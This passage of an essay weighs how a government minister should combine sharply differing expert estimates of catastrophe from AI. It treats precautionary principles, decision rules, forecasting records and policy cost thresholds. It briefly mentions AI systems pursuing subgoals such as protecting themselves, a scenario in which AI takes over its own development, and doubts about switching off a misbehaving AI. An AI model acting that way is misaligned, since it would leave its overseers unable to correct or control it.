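The minister would also need more confidence to defer to the skeptics than to the concerned camp. Suppose she is 90% sure that the concerned camp's 20% is the right reading of the evidence, and gives the skeptics' 0.12% the remaining 10%. Her own estimate should then be about 18%, close to the concerned camp's. If she is 90% sure of the skeptics instead, her estimate should be about 2.1%, nearly 18 times theirs, because the 10% chance that the concerned camp is right adds two percentage points. Even if she were 99% sure of the skeptics,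 her estimate would be 0.32%. A weighted geometric mean of the odds is less sensitive to the higher estimate and gives 0.2% when she is 90% sure of the skeptics, but it does not treat her weights as the chances that each camp is right.

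## The case for precaution

A small doubt about the skeptics multiplies the minister's estimate of the risk, while an equal doubt about the concerned camp barely lowers it. Defenders of precaution start from a similar asymmetry in the consequences of being wrong. A government that guards against a nonexistent danger wastes money and opportunities, but one that ignores a real danger of extinction cannot correct its mistake if extinction follows.

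People already treat false positives and false negatives unequally in other settings. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price borrows a comparison between emergency rooms and criminal courts from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms check many healthy people for heart attacks to miss as few real ones as possible, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones as far as possible.

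### What the principle requires

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, states that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective environmental protection. A minister who applied this principle to AI could not reject a safety law merely because experts disagree, but she could still reject it as too expensive or unlikely to work.

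The 1998 Wingspread Statement, published by the Science and Environmental Health Network, goes further by calling for precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect. It also places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public." *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) classes it as a strong version of the principle, in which the mere possibility of severe damage justifies measures, usually bans, whatever they cost. In the moderate versions common in legal texts, that possibility is a reason for precautions but does not require unlimited ones.

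While experts are split, the side with the burden of proof will usually lose. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers how countries that had agreed to limit AI development might later end the agreement. One sign that it was safe to do so would be a scientific consensus that the risk had fallen far enough. If the countries required that consensus, a split like today's would keep the limits in place. With the same split, a government that required a consensus on danger before acting would never have imposed them.

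The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a much narrower core principle. As Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, summarizes it, a government should take a precaution when four conditions hold:

1. Nobody knows anything about the probabilities of the possible outcomes.
2. The precaution is sure to prevent catastrophe.
3. It costs very little.
4. Every alternative might lead to catastrophe.

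AI policy fails at least the second condition, because nobody has a measure that is sure to work, and the most drastic measures would also fail the third. Steel objects that the four conditions describe an easy choice on which many rules agree, so the conditions don't show which rule to follow when the choice is hard. The philosopher Thalos argues in *There is no core to precaution* (2009) that a handful of practices from navigation capture people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does.

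Steel's account adds a proportionality requirement with two parts, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome of the precautions that are consistent. Steel gives the example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If no version of the principle can consistently recommend a preemptive war, the principle cannot justify one.

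It is hard to write a precautionary rule for AI that gives consistent advice. Suppose a government bans any activity that might cause a catastrophe. Banning AI might also cause one, for example by leaving people without a tool they need against a future pandemic, so the rule would forbid its own ban. *Unifying 'the' Precautionary Principle?* (Rechnitzer 2022) describes Steel's remedy, which is to choose a safety target first and then find the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice. The government might therefore act only on dangers for which experts can describe a plausible mechanism and offer some evidence. It would have to apply the same standard to warnings that its precautions were dangerous.

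### Three arguments from disagreement

One argument for precaution is that unresolved disagreement among experts shows that nobody has ruled out serious harm. Price thinks that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He gives the example of a disagreement at NASA about the space shuttle. After Challenger exploded in 1986, managers told investigators that they had aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. An outsider who knew only that the two figures differed by a factor of a thousand could not have told which was right, but could have seen that the lower one was not established.

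Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, which he estimates at about one per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. The skeptic's estimate of 0.12% is 12,000 times higher. A flight and a century of AI development are hardly comparable, but the skeptic's figure would still exceed the limit after a large adjustment for the difference. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, a 0.12% chance of it would mean 9.6 million expected deaths.

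The median skeptic's estimate is high enough to make the risk worth attention, so disagreement matters more as a reply to people who dismiss the risk altogether. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, records speakers who call AI doom speculation and say nobody can validly assign it a probability. A minister who had heard only from them might treat the risk as zero, and the dissent of other qualified people gives her a reason not to. That dissent isn't enough to decide which precautions to take, or whether to spend the money on AI risk at all, since other speakers in the analysis consider nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens more credible threats.

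The second argument is that doubt about one's own reasoning raises very low estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is sound. The full risk also includes what might happen if it isn't:

risk = (chance the reasoning is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

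Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is flawed, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Serious mistakes are common enough for this to matter in practice. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven relied on a calculation that put the chance of converting the Earth into "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues note that a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each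 step would add up to a 0.3% chance that something was wrong. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed an actual flaw. The calculation treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been here to observe it. When the researchers corrected the flaw, the upper limit on the risk fell to less than one in a trillion per year.

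The same formula affects the two AI experts very differently. Suppose each has a 5% chance of having reasoned badly, and that the risk is 5% if so:

- The skeptic's estimate becomes 0.95 × 0.12% + 0.05 × 5%, or 0.36%.
- The concerned expert's becomes 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 5%, or 19.25%.

The skeptic's estimate triples, while the concerned expert's falls by less than a twentieth. The effect on a combined estimate depends on the formula. The geometric mean of the odds rises from 1.7% to 2.9%, but the plain average falls slightly, from 10.06% to 9.81%. This argument therefore gives no extra reason for precaution to a minister who already uses the plain average of the experts' estimates.

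Both 5% figures are invented, and the second matters more because doubt raises an estimate only if the risk given a mistake is higher than the estimate. Ord and colleagues reply that for extremely low estimates practically any value will be higher. That is clearly right about the Large Hadron Collider, where, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. It is less obvious for an estimate of 0.12%. A skeptic who starts from the record of past technologies, none of which has ended humanity, could put the risk at 0.05% even if his specific arguments fail. He could also say that 0.12% already allows for his being wrong. Forecasters often mean their estimates to include all their uncertainty, and correcting such an estimate again would count the same doubt twice.

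The disagreement itself affects the other figure, the chance of a mistake. If two peers have the same evidence and cannot both be right, each should assign at least a 50% chance to having reasoned badly. With 50% in place of 5%, the skeptic's estimate rises to 2.56% and the concerned expert's falls to 12.5%. Skeptics can reduce the chance of a mistake by finding independent arguments for the same conclusion. If two such arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed, both fail only 0.25% of the time, and the corrected estimate is 0.13% instead of 0.36%. The physicists who assessed the risk from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used this approach. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that if both arguments failed, the survival of dense stars showed that the Earth was safe.

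Third, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a field this divided is too immature to be trusted with a dangerous technology. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, they contrast AI with the Manhattan Project, where they say almost all the scientists would have agreed that global thermonuclear war risked catastrophe. They ask readers to imagine physicists who could "grow" nuclear bombs without understanding them. In this scenario, most of the field's most honored members warn of radiation that would kill distant civilians, and the rest call this ridiculous. Few people would let such physicists keep growing larger bombs before they had settled the argument.

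This argument does not depend on an estimate of the risk. A city can refuse to open a bridge because its engineers disagree about whether it will stand, without knowing how likely it is to fall. However, much of the disagreement about AI concerns economics, politics and how society will respond, and it could persist even if people understood the machines perfectly. An immature field may also be bad at judging which precautions work. The argument therefore best supports measures that would help the field mature, such as research into how AI systems work and tests before release. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that disagreement does not prove their view that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

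### Choosing a policy without choosing an expert

None of the three arguments shows how much a government should pay for safety. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for someone who has a set of probabilities instead of just one. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and a policy that costs 1 unit would cut the risk by a tenth. If the skeptic's probability of 0.12% is right, the policy raises the expected loss from 1.2 to 2.08, which is 1.08 from the remaining risk plus the policy's cost. If the concerned expert's 20% is right, the policy lowers the expected loss from 200 to 181, again including its cost.

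| | Expected loss at 0.12% | Expected loss at 20% | Worst expected loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 1.2 | 200 | 200 | 19 |
| Policy | 2.08 | 181 | 181 | 0.88 |

Maximin expected utility picks the option with the lowest worst-case expected loss. That loss is 181 with the policy and 200 without it, so the rule picks the policy.

The minimax regret rule selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option does than the best one available. A minister's regret is 0.88 if she adopts the policy and the skeptic is right, and 19 if she rejects it and the concerned expert is right, so this rule also selects the policy.

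The third rule, Peter Walley's maximality, forbids an option only if some alternative has a better expected result on every probability in the set. Doing nothing is better on the skeptic's estimate and the policy is better on the concerned expert's, so the minister may do either. The rule would still forbid a complete ban that cost 300 and removed all the risk, because doing nothing is better on both estimates. Elkin suggests maximin and maximality as precautionary rules but words maximality more strictly, permitting an act only if it is best on every expert's probabilities. Under that wording, neither doing nothing nor the policy would be permissible in this example.

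Maximin and minimax regret can disagree. If the policy cost 15, its worst expected loss would be 195, and it would still be the better option under maximin. But its greatest regret would be 14.88, against 5 for doing nothing, so doing nothing would be better under minimax regret. With only two options like these, minimax regret gives the same answer as a plain average of the highest and lowest estimates. Maximin is more cautious. For a policy that reduces the risk, it gives the same answer as adopting the concerned expert's 20%, so the choice would stay the same even if the skeptic lowered his estimate a thousandfold.

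*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) recommends maximin for AI. Tokson relies on a survey that he says shows most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, that was true only of people who answered the question about losing control of AI. Tokson also argues against Narayanan and Kapoor, because he reads them as wanting policymakers to ignore catastrophic risks that nobody can quantify. Their position is milder, since they support policies that would help at any level of risk. Tokson accepts that a regulation could still be unjustified if it prevented too much innovation.

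### The risks of precaution

The best-known objection to the precautionary principle is that precautions create risks of their own, including lost innovation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* that the strong version "condemns the very steps that it requires," because every regulation creates risks. Taken literally, it would forbid regulation, inaction and everything in between. People who think it gives clear advice have usually noticed only some of the risks. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar report critics' example that banning pesticides in developing countries may increase the spread of malaria. Slowing AI could likewise delay medical treatments, and people who die waiting for them lose as much as people who die in an accident.

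Steel's consistency requirement answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show which risks are greater. The decision rules can account for both kinds of risk if the minister includes them in the figures. Suppose a third expert agrees that the risk is 20% but thinks the policy would raise it to 22%, perhaps by driving AI development to a less careful country. The expected loss is then 200 without the policy and 221 with it. The policy's worst expected loss is now 221 and its greatest regret is 21, so both maximin and minimax regret reject it. Precaution therefore favors restricting AI only if the minister has good reason to dismiss warnings that the restriction would backfire.

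Sunstein accepts a limited form of precaution. In *Laws of Fear*, he finds maximin appealing for potential catastrophes whose probabilities scientists cannot estimate. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general but attractive under four conditions. One is uncertainty so deep that regulators cannot assign probabilities. His later article *‘We simply do not know’* mentions that some people regard the risk of extinction from AI as uncertain in this way. However, Sunstein sees a difficulty with maximin when avoiding the worst case would mean giving up very large gains, which AI may also offer.

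Supporters of a rival "proactionary" principle want governments to promote innovation and deal with problems as they arise. They point out that under uncertainty there is as much reason for hope as for fear. One reply, cited by Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, is that someone may play Russian roulette with their own life, but not with the life of a person who hasn't agreed to it, however small the risk. Most people have never agreed to bear the risks of advanced AI. They haven't agreed to wait longer for its benefits either, but extinction would be permanent and a delay need not be.

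### Trade-offs and Peterson's theorems

Martin Peterson uses two impossibility theorems to argue that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a rule for action. Stewart (2024) restates and extends these theorems in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*.

The first concerns a rule to prefer whichever option is less likely to lead to a fatal outcome, and to treat options as equal if they are equally likely to. Suppose two policies each carry a 1% chance of a fatal outcome. Under one, nine-tenths of that chance is a disaster humanity would recover from, and under the other, nine-tenths of it is extinction. The rule ranks the policies equally, which conflicts with the obvious thought that, other things being equal, it is better for the worse outcome to be less likely.

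Peterson's second theorem concerns a weaker rule, which compares only equally bad disasters whose probabilities are not negligible and differ by enough to matter. This rule conflicts with the idea that ordinary benefits can ever compensate for such a difference. If cutting the risk from 20% to 18% is enough to matter, the rule requires the cut no matter how many ordinary benefits are lost. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves similar results and concludes that precaution is difficult to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

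Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle really incoherent?*, replies that Peterson assumes too much, because people often invoke precaution when they cannot compare the likelihoods of some events, or the values of fatal and ordinary outcomes. But Stewart shows that the contradictions remain even without assuming that these comparisons can be made. The second theorem requires only that a person would accept a single trade-off of the forbidden kind.

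It is better to accept trade-offs than to insist that safety always comes first. Maximin expected utility already accepts them, because it would reject the policy in the table if the policy cost 25. Stewart suggests a two-step rule. The minister first discards every option that is not best on at least one probability in her set, then applies maximin to the rest. Both options in the table survive the first step, and maximin then selects the policy. This rule is a weaker kind of precaution than the Wingspread Statement's, but a minister can follow it without contradicting herself.

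### One alarmed expert

Maximin gives whoever has the highest estimate a lot of influence over the decision. If the minister's set includes Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%, the worst expected loss without the policy rises from 200 to 999, and she would accept almost any policy that cost less than 100. Stewart's first step does not prevent this, because it keeps any option that has at least one probability in its favor.

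Price considers a related worry, known as Pascal's mugging, that someone could block any activity by claiming it carries a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous disaster. He replies that decision-makers must rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues address alarms that come with no plausible mechanism. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out. Concern about AI is also widely shared among researchers, nearly half of whom gave a risk of at least 10% in the 2023 survey. These replies deal with cranks, but they don't help with a real expert whose estimate is far above everyone else's.

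A minister could instead follow a rule that gives the worst case more weight without letting it decide everything. Buchak (2023) shows, in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, that either of two reasons can support such a rule. The first is that people who cannot assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavorable. The second, which she thinks is the better foundation for precaution, is that worse outcomes deserve extra attention even when the probabilities are known.

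The extra weight would have to be small to keep one expert from dominating. In the earlier example, a hundred experts put the risk at 1% and one put it at 90%, for an average of 1.9%. A minister who gave half the weight to the highest estimate and half to the average would act as if the risk were 46%. If she gave the highest estimate only a tenth of the weight, she would still act as if the risk were 10.7%, more than ten times what all but one of her advisers believe. Whether that is prudent depends on how much reason she has to trust the one who disagrees.

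## Whether either camp has earned more trust

The choice between averaging the camps' views with equal weights and deferring to one camp depends on whether the camps are peers. The minister can test this by looking at how each camp's past forecasts turned out, what its members know, how independently they formed their views, and what they stand to gain.

### Forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament offers the best test so far. Its 169 participants, superforecasters and domain experts, answered 172 questions about AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and other subjects. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On four measures of AI progress, the groups had given these probabilities to what actually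 happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

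Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters were further off. One way to turn this record into weights is to give each group half the weight at first, then multiply each group's weight by the probability it gave to what happened. The QuALITY result alone would then give the experts 68% of the weight, and the Olympiad result alone would give them 79%. If the four results were independent, together they would give the experts more than 98%. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, and anyone who misjudged that was likely to miss all of them, so the four results provide little more evidence than one.

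Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts also expected faster change in AI than the superforecasters did, which made their AI forecasts more accurate. If experts generally expect too much of the technology they study, their better record on AI may be partly luck.

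Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Much of the disagreement between the camps is about when trends will break, and a good score on such questions is weak evidence that someone can predict that.

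The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views on existential risk, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The minister therefore cannot argue that the better forecasters favor one camp's number. Perhaps skill at short-run forecasting doesn't help with the long-run question. But 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, and a score that combines questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices could hide a connection that exists for AI alone. A few months before the tournament opened, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests suit existential risk poorly, because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed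 by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### Newer scores, and forecasts that were too fast

More recent scoring of AI forecasts supports the same conclusion. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also concludes that his own forecasts underestimated progress.

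Superforecasters have since changed their minds. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports how its panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the superforecasters' mean rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The median superforecaster now expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years sooner than the median expert does. Both groups may again have underestimated how fast AI would improve. They expected it to complete tasks of up to about three and a half hours at that reliability by the end of 2026, and one model had passed three hours by May 8.

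Members of the concerned camp have also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has AI take over its own development and become superintelligent during 2027. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, graded the scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on a test of real programming problems by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly higher than the scenario predicted.

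Geoffrey Hinton also made a well-known wrong prediction, that AI would make radiologists obsolete. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists it as one of four failures among five settled forecasts. But the site picks the most prominent predictions, so its failure rate is weak evidence about either camp as a whole.

A larger test comes from a survey in which 421 people forecast AI developments during 2025. They were an alarmed group. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Epoch AI, a research group, found that their median forecasts were mostly close on five tests of AI ability. They were less accurate about AI's effects:

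- They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse to "high," and it did.
- They expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in combined annualized revenue, and the total was $30.4 billion.
- They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

Only the last of these errors made AI seem more alarming to the public than it was. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees a similar pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier forecast by the lead writer of *AI 2027*. Its technical predictions mostly came true, while those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly didn't. The concerned camp's record is therefore weakest on how governments and the public respond to AI, and the chance of catastrophe depends partly on that response.

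### What each camp knows

A camp could deserve more weight because its members know more. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 took the survey. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as protecting themselves. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

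The least concerned respondents knew the fewest safety concepts. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight," meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

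That is plausible for some skeptics, but the survey can't show it. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so their concern may have led to their knowledge. Knowing a field's ideas also doesn't make them true, since the people who know most about astrology are probably also the most likely to believe in it. The connection was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the opinion that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about machine learning, so a skeptic could reply that they worry because they don't understand how the systems work.

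Field also gave respondents a short reading, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and found no clear change in their views. A few minutes of reading is a poor test of whether ignorance explains skepticism. The 2023 adversarial collaboration was a much better test, because its skeptics spent weeks on the concerned camp's arguments. They still barely changed their estimates. A minister can reasonably discount a researcher who dismisses the risk without having read the case for it, but she can't discount those skeptics for that reason.

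### How many independent opinions there are

If neither camp knows more than the other, she could count their members, but the counts depend heavily on who joins each profession and who answers each survey. People who find AI alarming are more likely to take up safety research and presumably less likely to spend their careers building more powerful AI. Safety researchers would therefore be more worried than developers even if the evidence favored neither side. In Field's survey, safety researchers rated the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated at an average of 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

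Recruitment makes this worse. Most of Field's safety researchers, about ten people, came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. The 421 forecasters mostly came through a newsletter and posts on X by AI Digest, the project that ran their survey. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration also came largely through one network. A group's worry is weak evidence of danger if people joined because they were already worried, though this doesn't make their opinions wrong. An expert who changed camps after studying the subject would be more informative.

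Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organization RAND, point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. A standard formula from statistics shows how much this can matter. If *n* people are equally accurate and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*, averaging their opinions reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

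independent opinions = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation within a camp were 0.5, its 11 members would count as 1.8 independent opinions, and a thousand members would count as only 2. Nobody has measured the correlation within either camp, but unless it is very low, adding members soon makes little difference.

Language models are an extreme case. Kauk questioned 241 of them, and their answers clustered around 10% and varied only a fifth as much as those of human researchers. Although the models came from 33 developers, their judgments may not be independent, because they may have seen both the survey question and its published results in training. They referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones, but their average estimate was about the same, as one would expect if they had learned from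 increasingly similar texts.

The models' agreement is weak evidence, even though the Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems are about as accurate as superforecasters on short-run questions. Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This result is harder to explain as an echo of human opinion, but price is only a rough guide to ability, and more capable models may remember more of what worried people have written. Kauk suggests testing whether the models still give similar estimates when developers leave published ones out of the training data. Until someone does that, a minister who has already considered the human experts' views should give the models' estimates almost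 no additional weight.

### Money and reputation

Interests could bias either camp. AI companies gain if investors think their products are powerful and regulators think they are safe. Safety organizations depend on donors who take the risk seriously, and forecasters want to protect their reputations for sobriety. Having a motive doesn't prove bias, however. Researchers have measured how company funding affects the results of drug trials, but nobody seems to have measured how far these motives shift experts' estimates of existential risk.

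There is better evidence that companies' interests affect how they measure AI. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI paid for a mathematics benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not learn this until OpenAI announced its own model's results. Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking and released a different version. Outside testers also often get substantially lower scores than developers report. The minister should therefore prefer independent tests, but inflated scores don't clearly help either camp, because they make AI look both more useful and more dangerous.

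Guessing at motives can also lead to mistakes. A person's stake in a question is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't show in which direction those claims are wrong. Many of the 421 forecasters thought that companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a test of hacking ability, since these would invite scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why their median forecast was 62% when the actual result was 82%. Company leaders had an obvious motive to exaggerate, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than the median expert did. Yet in Todd's comparison, the company leaders were closer to the truth about recent progress than superforecasters, who had much less at stake.

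### How far from equal weights

The evidence clearly favors one side only on the pace of AI progress, where it favors the domain experts over the superforecasters. On that subject a minister could reasonably give the experts about 70% of the weight. But the experts in the tournament were not the concerned camp, whose estimates of existential risk are much higher than those of most AI experts. The pace of progress is also only one of the four main sources of the gap between the camps. Nobody has a track record of predicting whether AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, or how hard it would be to kill everyone, and the concerned camp's record on how society will respond looks poor. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers' knowledge of the subject relative to superforecasters' skill at prediction.

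A modest shift toward the concerned camp, to perhaps 60–40, therefore seems reasonable, and 2 to 1 seems close to the limit. It would change the combined estimates from earlier as follows:

| Weight on the concerned camp | Plain average of 20% and 0.12% | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 12.0% | 2.9% |
| 67% | 13.4% | 4.1% |

These changes are smaller than the difference between the formulas. Full deference to either camp would take much stronger evidence. To go from 50% to 90% confidence that one camp has the right reading, the minister would need evidence nine times as likely if that camp is right as if the other is.

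The minister could also ask the skeptics for new estimates, since theirs date from 2023 and they may already have learned from their mistakes. Suppose that in 2023 a skeptic saw a 10% chance of rapid AI progress, and put the risk of catastrophe at 1% with rapid progress and 0.02% without it. The skeptic's overall estimate would have been 0.12%. If the skeptic now sees a 50% chance of rapid progress and leaves the other two figures unchanged, the overall estimate rises to 0.51%. With equal weights and the concerned camp still at 20%, the geometric mean of the odds would double to 3.5%, while the plain average would barely change. If the minister used the new estimate, she should not also reduce the skeptic's weight for having underestimated AI progress, because that would count the same mistake twice.

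## When the disagreement changes what should be done

The minister's estimate of the risk can change if she weights the camps differently or asks the skeptics for new figures, but her decision changes only if the estimate crosses the point at which acting becomes worthwhile. For many policies, both camps' estimates are on the same side of that point, so she can decide without knowing which camp is right.

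### The probability at which a policy pays for itself

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of *L*, and a policy that costs *C* would remove a fraction *f* of the risk. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the expected loss is *p* × *L* without the policy and *p* × (1 − *f*) × *L* + *C* with it. The policy is worthwhile if the loss it prevents, *p* × *f* × *L*, is greater than *C*. Dividing both by *f* × *L* gives the threshold probability, which is the policy's cost divided by the loss it would avoid if a catastrophe would otherwise occur:

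threshold = *C* ÷ (*f* × *L*)

In the earlier example, a catastrophe cost 1,000 units and the policy removed a tenth of the risk, so it would avoid a loss of 100. The choice then depends on the cost:

| Cost of the policy | Threshold | Skeptic at 0.12% | Concerned expert at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | Act | Act |
| 1 | 1% | Don't act | Act |
| 25 | 25% | Don't act | Don't act |

The camps disagree about whether to act only if the policy costs between 0.12 and 20 units. Within that range, the choice between the plain average and the geometric mean of the odds matters only for costs between 1.7 and about 10 units. At a cost of 1 unit, a minister should act even if she gives the concerned expert's reading only a 4.4% chance of being correct, because that is enough to bring her weighted average to 1%. If she followed maximin, she would act at any cost below 20 units.

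Real experts also disagree about how well a policy would work, so their thresholds differ. If the skeptic thinks the policy that costs 0.1 units would remove only a hundredth of the risk, his threshold rises from 0.1% to 1%, and he no longer supports it. Side benefits lower the threshold, because the minister can subtract them from the cost. If they cover the whole cost, the threshold is zero. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for policies of this kind, which help even if the risk is negligible. A policy that makes catastrophe more likely has no threshold, and the minister should reject it whatever the estimate of the risk, unless it has large benefits of another kind.

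### Where actual measures fall

Reporting rules are among the less burdensome measures. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced AI models report their safety test results and security measures. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, estimate the burden as about five companies each sending one email every few months. Defining what companies must report may be harder than reporting it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, nobody has settled which incidents count as "critical."

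Outside testing costs more, but still very little compared with the possible loss. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Congress to give the government's AI testing center, CAISI, at least $84 million a year. Over ten years that is about $2.50 per American. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they set safety rules (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). At that value, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers each American's chance of being killed by AI by one in four million. Nobody knows how much risk testing removes, but to justify the spending, CAISI would have to remove only about one five-thousandth of the risk if the skeptic's estimate of 0.12% is right, or one part in 800,000 if the concerned expert's 20% is right.

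Weakening a measure doesn't necessarily make it easier to justify. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a proposal for mandatory testing in which CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. These terms reduce both the cost to companies and the protection, and the threshold depends on the ratio of cost to protection.

The Institute for Progress also wants agreed guidelines for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) from theft, but it does not estimate the cost of following them. Basic protection is useful against ordinary industrial spies, so even a skeptic has reason to want it. Keeping out a foreign intelligence service would presumably cost far more and slow research, and the camps might disagree about whether that was worthwhile.

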